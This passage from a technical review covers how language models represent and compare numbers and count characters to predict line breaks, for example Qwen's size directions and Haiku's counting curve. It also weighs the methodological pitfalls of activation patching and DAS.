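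The patch gives the first number the size of 60 but leaves 3 in the prompt, so the model identifies the first number as larger and outputs the number in that position, 3. It must therefore store the position of the larger number and get the digits separately. The main measurements used two-digit numbers. For example, when the patch came from a prompt with 99 and 61, the model answered 12 to a prompt with 12 and 61.

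The table shows how often a patch made the model write the smaller number in the base prompt. In the first column, the two prompts differ in the first number, and in the second column, they differ in the second number.

| Patch | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Size direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
| Whole vector at the first number, layer 13 | 0.3% | – |
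| Size direction at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 78.5% |
| Whole vector at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 11.5% |
| Plane for both sizes, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Direction for the result, layer 15 | 100% | 65.0% |

The low score for the whole vector at the second number is further evidence that the model copies digits. When the source was 55 and 70 and the base was 55 and 33, the model output 30. It selected the second position, then copied the 3 from the unpatched first digit and the 0 from the patched vector. When only the first digit was scored, this patch succeeded 98 percent of the time.

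The failure at the first number is more troubling, because even the first digit was right only 7.2 percent of the time. Replacing the whole vector makes the same change along the size direction as the successful patch, so the rest of the vector must have canceled most of that change's effect. Later layers do respond to the size direction, but the patch may exaggerate how much that direction normally contributes. Hindupur and colleagues say that most of their experiments show which directions are enough to change the answer, not which ones the model needs.

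### Three numbers and other prompts

Given three numbers, Qwen seems to record at each new number whether it is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 20, it would mark the 70 but not the 20. At the end, a head in layer 20 attends to the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model searches for the last marked number, but they leave this step to future work. Patches to the first or second number shifted the scores of the possible answers but almost never changed the answer.

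Different models may also compare numbers differently. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?" and swapped the numbers to create pairs of prompts for patching. In four Qwen models, one or two heads in the later layers had large effects at the last token. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over more components.

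The most important head in Qwen2.5-7B was in layer 18, whereas Hindupur and colleagues had found one in layer 14. The two could have different functions, since the head in layer 14 brings the numbers together and the one in layer 18 acts where the model answers. Bhardia and colleagues argue that the later heads create the comparison signal, because the main directions of variation in the vectors entering their layer do not separate yes from no. But attention heads read from other tokens, so the later heads may instead copy a comparison the model has already made at the second number.

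### Why size is enough to compare but not to add

To choose the larger of 60 and 10, a model only has to get their order right. Its estimate of each number could be off by 20 and it would still pick 60, whose exact digits it can copy from the prompt. To add 27 and 35, it has to produce exactly 62, which is not in the prompt. An estimate of size alone is rarely precise enough for that, which is why adding positions along GPT-J's number line usually gave the wrong sum.

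Periodic features supply the missing precision because they place neighboring numbers far apart. This spacing also makes circles with short periods nearly useless for comparison. On the circle with period 10, 10 and 60 are at the same point. The number 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180 degrees, so the shortest path from 27 to 35 goes backward, as if 35 were smaller.

This explains how one encoding could serve both tasks, but the addition experiments mainly used GPT-J and Llama, while the detailed comparison experiment used Qwen. A direct test would swap the size direction and the short circles separately in one model. If the account is right, the size direction should control which number the model picks as larger, and the circles should control the last digit of a sum.

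Rough size is less useful when the numbers are close, and Hindupur and colleagues tested patches only on two-digit numbers that differed by at least 10 and three-digit numbers that differed by at least 100. Qwen also answers correctly for close pairs such as 61 and 62, so it may use additional information for them. Comparing a character count with a line width also requires more precision, and a model can use the curve itself for that comparison.

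### Close numbers, mixed notation and units

Comparisons may depend on how models encode a number's individual digits as well as its size. Levy and Geva link models' numerical errors, which are often spread across the digits of the answer, to a separate encoding of each digit.

A number's size matters more when the digits cannot be compared directly, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on such questions. In Mistral-7B, a linear probe recovered each number's size with a typical error of 2.3 percent. Across the models, comparing the two sizes estimated by the probes was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15 percent of each other. A separate probe that predicted which number was larger did better on close pairs and was right at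 least 93 percent of the time overall.

The models themselves answered only 50 to 70 percent of the questions correctly. Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, even though the probe could read the right answer from its activations 96 percent of the time. Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy to 91.6 percent. It rose to 94.8 percent when the models were also trained to make the comparison easier for a probe to read. Yuchi and colleagues did not change activations while the models were answering, so they can't show why the information in the activations had so little effect on the answers.

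Units create a similar problem, because the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the quantities is

(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

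A model could compare 110 cm with 1.2 m by weighing the difference in the numbers, which favors 110 cm, against the difference in the units, which favors 1.2 m by slightly more. It could instead convert both lengths to meters and compare 1.1 with 1.2. Both methods always give the same answer, so a model's accuracy doesn't show which one it uses.

Sasaki and colleagues used DAS to swap in the number difference from one source prompt and the unit difference from another. At the last token of the second quantity in Qwen3-4B-Base, the IIA was 0.88 to 0.96 at the layers they report in detail (chance is 0.5). Swapping in two converted lengths worked less well at every layer. All the models they tested made more mistakes when the quantities were nearly equal.

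These results suggest that the models keep numbers and units partly separate instead of relying only on an exact conversion. They do not show that the models subtract one number from the other, because each subspace had 512 dimensions, enough to hold both numbers separately, and replacing both would also transfer their difference.

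## Counting characters and tracking the end of a line

In nearly all the tasks so far, the quantities appear in the prompt as numerals or words. Some text, however, depends on a quantity that isn't written anywhere in it. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. Its input is a list of tokens, which doesn't directly show how many characters each token contains.

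*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. In the paper's running example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 9 characters including the space before it. The line already has 42 characters, so only 8 remain and the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which needs only 4 characters and would fit.

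The researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### From token lengths to a character count

The count begins with the lengths of individual tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of all tokens with the same number of characters, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 formed a rippling circle, so a token's length is available before the first layer.

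Adding up the lengths is harder, because an attention head's weights sum to one. A head delivers an average of what it reads, and the average token is about as long on a short line as on a long one. Haiku's counting heads use the last newline as a reference point. For the first s tokens of a line, such a head attends to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over as many as r recent tokens. Tokens have about 4 characters on average, so the head's attention to the newline gives a rough count:

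- full attention to the newline points to about 4s characters
- no attention to the newline points to at least about 4(s + r) characters

For one head in the first layer, s is about 4 and r is about 8, which gives 16 and 48 characters. The head also adjusts its estimate when the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

A single head gives only a crude estimate of the count, and its output varies almost entirely along one direction. Other heads shift their attention at other points in the line, and their summed outputs trace a curve. The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Adding the second layer's heads, 11 in all, raises the R² to 0.97.

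### A curve covered by features

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count along a curve rather than a straight number line, although a linear probe applied after the first two layers can predict the count with an R² of 0.985. They averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and needed six directions to account for 95 percent of the variation among the averages. In the first three directions, the averages form a shape like a helix. A linear probe still works because the count rises steadily along one direction, however much the curve bends in the others.

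The researchers also trained a dictionary of 10 million features to reconstruct Haiku's activations. Ten of these features track the character count, each over its own range. At "called", two of them were active, one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other roughly 45 to 65. Because the ranges overlap, the relative strengths of two or three active features indicate where the count lies between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely. Their ranges widen as the count grows, so the encoding is coarser for long lines. Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the ranges reflect the model's own encoding.

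### Why a curve separates neighbors better

Suppose a model has to encode the counts from 1 to 150 as vectors no longer than 1. This limit is realistic because transformers rescale vectors before using them, so making them longer helps little. On a line from −1 to 1, neighboring counts are 2/149 ≈ 0.013 apart. Bending the line into a half-circle of radius 1 increases the distance to 0.021. This gain is small, but a curve can also wind through more dimensions. The last row of the table adds a second circle that repeats every 30 characters and shrinks both radii to 0.71 so that the vectors still have length 1.

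| Encoding | Distance between 42 and 43 | Distance between 42 and 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.013 | 0.403 |
| Half-circle | 0.021 | 0.622 |
| Half-circle and a circle with period 30 | 0.149 | 0.440 |

Noise of 0.05 would shift a vector by almost four counts on the line, but on the winding curve it would shift the vector by only a third of the distance to the next count. The disadvantage of the winding curve is that 42 and 72 are closer together than on the half-circle, because they share a point on the second circle. They are still about three times as far apart as neighboring counts.

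Haiku's vectors show a similar compromise. Vectors for neighboring counts are similar, those for counts somewhat further apart are partly opposite, and those for counts even further apart are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this rippling pattern arises whenever many vectors, each meant to resemble only its neighbors, must fit into a few dimensions. They simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its six nearest neighbors on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into the same pattern.

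The curve is also close to a set of Fourier features. Sines and cosines of the count explain at most 10 percent less of the variation than the same number of principal components. The helix for written numbers also combines a direction for size with circles, but its circles with short periods follow the decimal digits, which a character count does not have.

### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses this curve, the researchers first removed the curve's main directions from the activations at one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. Removing the same number of random directions had little effect.

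They then moved the count along the curve in the aluminum example, using

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average vector for a count of 42 and μ_c the average for a chosen count c. They made this substitution in three neighboring early layers at "called" and at the token before it, "also", where they set the count 6 lower to keep the two consistent. Changing c changed whether Haiku broke the line. A substitution restricted to the six directions of the curve was enough.

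This is better evidence than the ablation, but it comes from a single prompt. Lines with more characters also tend to have more tokens, so the averages for 30 and 42 characters differ in both, and the counting heads' first estimate depends on the number of tokens. Swapping activations between lines with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters would show how much of the effect is due to characters alone.

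### Matching the count with the line width

Haiku also has to represent the line width. It stores the width of each completed line at the newline that ends it, and a few "boundary heads" compare this width with the current character count.

The head's query carries the count, and the newline's key carries the width. If both were positions on a line, the head's score for the newline would be proportional to their product. A count of 42 would then score twice as high with a width of 100 as with a width of 50, although the end of the line is much further away. On a circle, the score can depend on the difference instead. In a simplified version with one circle of period T, a head that rotates the count forward by ε characters gives the score

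score = cos(2π(i + ε − k)/T)

where i is the count and k the width. With ε = 8 and T = 150, a count of 42 has a score of 1 for a width of 50 and −0.5 for a width of 100. The head therefore attends to the newline when about 8 characters remain, whatever the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation in Haiku's weights. They trained probes for every count and every width, and compared the directions of the two sets. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a count direction and a width direction never exceeded about 0.25. After the boundary head's query and key weights transformed these directions, the similarity reached nearly 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

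One boundary head isn't enough to measure the remaining space, because its output can be similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Haiku has several such heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values in the relevant range. When these two dimensions were removed, the harm was again mainly to newline prediction. Replacing the values in these dimensions with their averages for other amounts of remaining space changed the newline prediction in the aluminum example.

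The researchers first looked for the mechanism with probes and patching alone, but made little progress. They had not distinguished the line width from the character count or expected to find the width only at newlines. They learned which quantities to look for from the dictionary features. It is still unclear how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, which usually differ by a few characters.

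### Whether the next word fits

Whether to break the line depends on both the remaining space and the length of the next word, as the examples of "tin" and "aluminum" show. Late in the network, one feature is active when the likely next word is too long for the remaining space. In the "aluminum" example, this feature raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two main inputs are a feature for the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching end of the line.

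Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors about 90 percent of the way through the network for each amount of space left on the line and each length of the next word. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions. When the researchers added the average vectors for every pair of values, a flat boundary separated the pairs in which the word fits from those in which it does not. With 8 characters left, for example, the boundary separates a word that needs 4 characters from one that needs 9. The curves for the two quantities bend only moderately here, perhaps because they cover a range of only about 15 characters. Qwen2.5-7B compares two written numbers in a similar way, with straight directions for their sizes.

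On real text, the same boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning it would rank a position where the line breaks above one where it continues 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors occur because the calculation uses the word that actually came next, which Haiku may not have expected. The evidence for this step is weaker than for the count, because the researchers did not test it by moving vectors across the boundary. They also did not determine how Haiku handles words of several tokens.

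### Strings that disrupt the count

If certain heads find the start of a line by attending to a newline, other text they attend to should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such text and found "@@", which marks the start of a section in a git diff (a listing of changes to code). When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line lengths, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and Haiku's newline prediction got worse.

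They repeated the test with 180 two-character strings. The original probability of a newline was 0.79. Most strings changed it moderately and left the newline as the top prediction, but a few, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", reduced it substantially. Nearly all of these occur in code or as separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to affect the prediction more.

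The effect of "@@" is good evidence for the account, since the researchers found the string by studying the heads and then confirmed that it changed the output. The wider correlation is less conclusive, because a string that looks like code may also weaken the evidence that the text is wrapped prose, which would lower the probability of a newline even if the count were correct. The researchers avoided this problem in another test by asking Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. The string caused errors there too, apparently because Haiku measured one of the pieces from the "@@" onward.

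### What open models reproduce

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in several open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a newline where one was due, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count. The table's last column gives the share of variation among the average vectors that three directions capture.

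| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The curve and the features with limited ranges both appeared in open models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the features that varied most with position had peaks spread across almost the whole line. The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone does not determine how well a model performs. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the gap to differences in training data.

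The count was easiest to decode in the third layer or later, usually the fifth or sixth, whereas Haiku has an accurate count after two layers. Three directions were enough in most models, compared with six in Haiku. The two Pythia models also show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to performance. The count is slightly easier to decode in the smaller one, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many newlines.

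In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve makes one full turn about every 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. The match could be an artifact of the method, because principal components of a smooth curve often resemble waves whose length depends on the range measured. Either way, the curve turns only about once over the whole range, unlike a digit circle, which has a period of 10.

Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the activations. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports an intervention in Llama-3.1-8B, which showed that the curve affects where this model breaks lines too. They removed the curve's three main directions at layer 5 and measured how many characters too early the model placed its first newline. At a line width of 150, the average error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

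In the same experiment, Todd and colleagues also removed three directions that probes had found for the count and for its sine and cosine. This had little effect for lines of up to 150 characters, even though the probes could read the count from those directions, which is a reason to be cautious about evidence from probes. The ideal helix accounted for 69 percent of the variation in the vectors along these directions for lines of up to 150 characters, but only 18 percent when they extended the range to 300, because the curve did not turn a second time.

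They then trained the first six layers to move the vectors at layer 5 closer to an ideal helix, without training the model on where to break a line. The average error over widths of up to 300 characters fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, and ordinary training on the text reduced it to 4.6. Using a straight line as the target gave an error of 8.4, and training a probe's output to equal the count gave 7.9. The improvement therefore comes mostly from a clearer count, and the helical shape adds a little.

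Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Copying the whole layer 5 vector reproduced the full improvement, so the training must also have changed something outside the three directions it targeted. This makes the training's success weaker evidence for the helix than it seems.

### Counting down to other limits

Language models also compare a position with a target length in tasks without wrapped lines. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length, and their combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached.

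Their causal test used prompts with two random strings of equal length, after which the model predicts a third string of the same length. They patched the activations at the closing marks of two strings of 10 to 24 characters into a prompt whose strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The target length must therefore be available at the closing marks, much as Haiku stores the line width at newlines.

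The patch replaced everything at those positions, so it does not show that the length lies on a curve. The evidence for a curve comes from the heads' queries and keys. In two of the three heads, a position in the string most closely matched the target length of the same value, and the similarities rippled as in Haiku. The third head matched early positions with longer targets. Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells in ordinary text, but Dunefsky and colleagues did not test whether the model depends on the heads in those cases.

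### Brackets, indentation and tables

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether similar curves encode other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They examined how deeply brackets are nested, how far a line of Python is indented, and the row and column of a table cell. As with the character count, they averaged the vectors for each value and looked for the main directions of variation.

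For bracket depth and table columns, a single direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation at middle and late layers. Bassi and Tomar regard this as a replication of the curve in Haiku, but a curve that lies almost entirely along one direction is nearly a straight line, and Haiku's curve needed six directions. The evidence for bracket depth is even weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical and only depth 0 differs clearly, so the direction may mainly distinguish text inside brackets from text outside them. Probes for bracket depth were at least 99 percent accurate on their training data but only 53 to 57 percent accurate on new data.

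Indentation is closer to the line-breaking case. In the Gemma models, its averages needed two or three directions. To find heads that rearrange them, Bassi and Tomar calculated

twist = 1 − correlation(distances in the residual stream, distances in the head's queries)

A twist of 0 means that the head preserves the relative distances between values. The highest twist for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. Qwen's twisting heads also largely kept the indentation levels in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with character counts. But a high twist alone does not show that a head compares two quantities, and the study did not identify a second quantity that these heads match with indentation.

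The digit counts of written numbers formed no clear curve. The averages for each count needed four or five directions and followed no obvious order, and heads with a high twist scrambled the order further.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced a token's coordinates along the three main directions with those of a token that had a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced probe accuracy from 94.7 to 28.2 percent, while replacing coordinates along random directions changed almost nothing. A large drop was to be expected, because they had chosen the directions that best separate the values. As they acknowledge, they measured only the probe's accuracy, so the experiment does not show that the models use these directions to write code or tables.

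### How the curve forms during training

Examining a trained model can reveal the curve but not whether the curve was necessary for learning the task. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer while it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text of one fixed width. The model improved abruptly, at the same time as its vectors for different character counts formed a curve.

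Chaudhari removed the directions that encode the character count at several stages of training. Removing them had no effect early on, but as the curve approached its final shape, removing them increasingly harmed the model's predictions and made it less likely to break the line. This is stronger evidence than timing alone that the model's ability to break lines is linked to the curve, because two changes can occur together without one depending on the other.

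The abrupt change resembles an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but falls in a few directions. Chaudhari found that such a direction appeared briefly during the transition, and the updates to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions. Starting the model with smaller weights delayed the transition.

A model trained on a single line width can learn to recognize one particular character count. Unlike Haiku, it doesn't need to infer the width from earlier lines or rotate one curve to match another, so the experiment cannot show how boundary heads develop. Training the same small model on text with several widths would show whether the count forms before the matching or the two develop together.

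## Why interventions succeed for some quantities and fail for others

In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers can swap the sum almost every time, but they have not found a subspace that reliably swaps the carry. Part of this difference may come from the model itself, because it must have the sum available at the last prompt token when it writes the answer as one token, but it can add correctly without forming a carry.

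The carry test is also stricter than the swap test. A patch that transfers both operands, or the model's entire prediction, passes a swap test for the sum but fails a carry test whenever the expected answer is right for neither prompt. The comparison test in Qwen2.5-7B is similarly strict, because the expected answer is the smaller number in the base prompt.

### Quantities that change together

A swap can identify a quantity only if swapping other quantities would give different answers. Suppose every source prompt has the same first operand as its base prompt, such as a source of 27+48 and a base of 27+35. Replacing the second operand gives 75, and so does replacing the sum, so even a perfect score can't show whether the subspace holds the second operand or the sum. If the source is 31+48 instead, replacing the second operand gives 75 and replacing the sum gives 79. The matched prompts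 that Mueller and colleagues used for the carry had the same problem, because the carry and the tens digit changed together.

Changing one quantity at a time can also show that a model does not use a value that probes find. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. For a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

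y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. If N is 255, B is 16 and D is 1, the quotient is 15.94 and the answer is 15. The networks got 99.8 percent of new combinations of N and B right. At the token for D, linear probes predicted B^D almost perfectly and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50. These results suggest that the networks compute the quotient at this token and then send it to the answer positions.

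Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the answer positions read from the D token with what they would have read in another prompt. When the two prompts differed only in D, the networks gave the other prompt's answer 99.8 percent of the time. This fits the proposed algorithm, but changing D also changes the quotient, so the result does not show which of the two the answer positions get from the token. When the prompts differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. If the answer positions read the quotient from this token, then changing N from 255 to 100, for example, should switch the answer from 15 to 6, because the quotient falls to 6.25. The answer positions therefore get D from this token but not the quotient, even though a probe can recover both there.

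The networks may still compute the quotient at the answer positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyze in detail. They searched for the important connections and found that N, B and D reach those positions by mostly separate routes. Probes could also recover much of the quotient before the networks were trained, so recovering it at the D token after training is not good evidence that the networks learned to compute it there.

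### Partial success and damage to other digits

Scoring only the next token can hide whether a patch moved the carry or the whole sum. In a model with single-digit tokens, patching from 27+35 into 21+35 gives 66 if only the carry moves and 62 if the whole sum moves. Both answers begin with 6, so both count as successful carry swaps when only the first token is scored. In Hindupur and colleagues' comparison experiment, one patch succeeded 98 percent of the time when scored on the first digit but 11.5 percent when scored on the whole answer.

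An even more lenient criterion counts any movement in the right direction as success. When Dalton patched the eight tokens before a column's calculation in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the probabilities moved toward the predicted digit in 42 percent of cases. A patch with random effects would do the same about half the time, so this result is not evidence of partial success. The average effect was close to zero and slightly in the wrong direction.

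Dalton also checked the digits that should have stayed the same. In the earlier version of the model, Boundless DAS changed the target digit in 1 of 64 pairs but altered other digits in 24. In the final version, it changed the target digit in 9 pairs and altered other digits in about 6. The intervention's main effect on the earlier version was therefore to damage the rest of the answer, while it usually left the final version's answer unchanged.

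### Where to patch and how much

A quantity that is easy to swap at one layer can look unreliable when researchers average the results over all layers. In Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice task, replacing the whole vector in Gemma-2-2B transferred the source's answer every time at the best layer, but only 61 percent of the time on average. Averaging does not explain the poor result for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, where DAS scored 65 percent even at the best layer and 54 percent on average.

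Searching many locations brings a different risk, because the best one may stand out by chance. Dalton compared 93 combinations of layer and number of tokens on only 16 problems, then tested the most promising one on 64 new problems, where it had no reliable effect.

An intervention can also fail because it swaps too few or too many dimensions. On the circle with period 10, the digit 7 has the coordinates (−0.31, −0.95) and the digit 5 has (−1, 0). A one-dimensional swap that copies only the first coordinate from 5 into 7 gives (−1, −0.95), which lies at 224 degrees, closest to the digit 6, a digit in neither prompt. The swap fails even though the circle encodes both digits perfectly. Swapping too many dimensions can change other quantities along with the intended one.

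### Leaving out wrong answers

Mueller and colleagues discard a pair of prompts if the model gets either one wrong. Without solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gets 96 percent of their addition problems right and Gemma-2-2B gets 65 percent. If errors were independent, 92 percent of pairs would remain for Llama but only 42 percent for Gemma. The two models are therefore scored on different selections of problems.

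The filter can also remove the cases most useful for studying carries. Suppose a model solves 99 percent of sums without a carry and 60 percent of sums with one, and the test starts with equal numbers of each. Only 38 percent of the sums left after filtering have a carry, and they are probably the easier ones. A successful swap on these sums would show little about why the model fails on the sums that were removed.

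Dalton's probe experiments had a related flaw, because they excluded problems whose written working the model never finished. The final version of Olmo finished all 64 two-digit test problems but only 16 of the 64 six-digit ones. Its probe accuracy therefore mostly reflects short sums, which can't have long chains of carries.

### Dormant pathways

Even a swap that always produces the predicted answer may not use the model's normal pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network whose output equals its input, x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and

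output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is 0 for every input, so the input normally reaches the output through the third. Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from 1, 0 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and changes the output through the second, a dormant pathway.

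They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name scored higher on average.

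| Patch | Reduction in the score gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on later layers. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies in these dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP did not reduce the gap. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that three important attention heads do not read made little difference.

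Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the residual stream less prone to this problem. This is reassuring because most DAS results on numbers come from the residual stream. But the size direction in Qwen2.5-7B shows the same warning sign, since swapping it at the first number changed the model's choice far more often than swapping the whole vector did.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such effects illusions. They point out that real activations vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a direction the model uses will usually have an ignored part. In the tiny network, Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit's direction the correct one. When Wu and colleagues remove the ignored part from it, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the test would reject that direction too.

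The reply gets that figure because it doesn't rescale the direction after removing the ignored part, which shortens it. Rescaling the direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, restores the output to 5. But the same procedure also gives 5 for the direction that uses the dormant pathway. The tiny network's output depends on only one direction among its hidden units, so this test can't distinguish the two directions. The comparison with the whole MLP in GPT-2 does not have this limitation.

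The reply also argues that switching at most 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 small gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues prefer the score gap because several components may each contribute part of an effect. On average, GPT-2 favors the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and closing 46.7 percent of the gap lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. The MLP direction therefore has a measurable effect, but it is too weak to change most answers.

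### When the map is too flexible

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carry might have a nonlinear encoding. A more flexible method than DAS could search for one, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a search can succeed too easily. They allow any invertible function φ in place of DAS's rotation. The experimenter computes φ(h) for both prompts, swaps the chosen coordinates, and applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation.

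The theorem shows that for any algorithm that solves the task, some φ gives a perfect IIA. It holds when the network also solves the task, the activations at each layer still identify the input, and every possible answer can result from some activation at each layer. The set of inputs must also be countable, and the network must have enough neurons to match the algorithm's variables.

Addition shows why this is possible. If a layer's activations identify both operands, φ can compute the carry and store it in a separate coordinate, whether or not the network uses a carry. After a swap sets the carry for 21+35 to 1, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the later layers answer 66 instead of 56. In that case φ computes the carry, and the network only converts the resulting activation into an answer.

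Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like those Makelov and colleagues used. With a flexible enough map φ, the IIA was close to 100 percent even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, linear maps scored well only after training, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. This gives some support for restricting the search to linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that choice formally.

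The theorem does not guarantee that a researcher can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. The flexible maps did poorly on test sentences with names absent from training. Evidence for a nonlinear carry would therefore need a similar test, such as training φ on sums with no 7 in the units column and then testing it on sums like 27+35. The same method should also score much lower on a copy of the model with random weights.

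### Steering along a curve

Straight-line steering can also fail because the points between two natural activations may not represent anything. On the circle with period 10, the digits 2 and 6 lie at 72 and 216 degrees. The midpoint between them has the correct angle for 4, but is only 0.31 from the center instead of 1. For opposite digits such as 0 and 5, the midpoint is the center, which favors no digit.

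In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths for steering activations in Llama-3.1-8B. Their tasks included weekday questions and sums about ages, such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the layer 28 vectors for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in small steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. They also fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model normally gives to the possible answers. The table shows how far the steered probabilities were from this second curve over the whole path, so lower numbers are better.

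| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the neighboring values in order. On the straight line, it often jumped between distant values, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any valid answer. But the design favors the curve, because the curve passes through the average activation for every answer along the way. On a path from Monday to Thursday, the model receives an activation typical of Tuesday, so Tuesday is an unsurprising answer.

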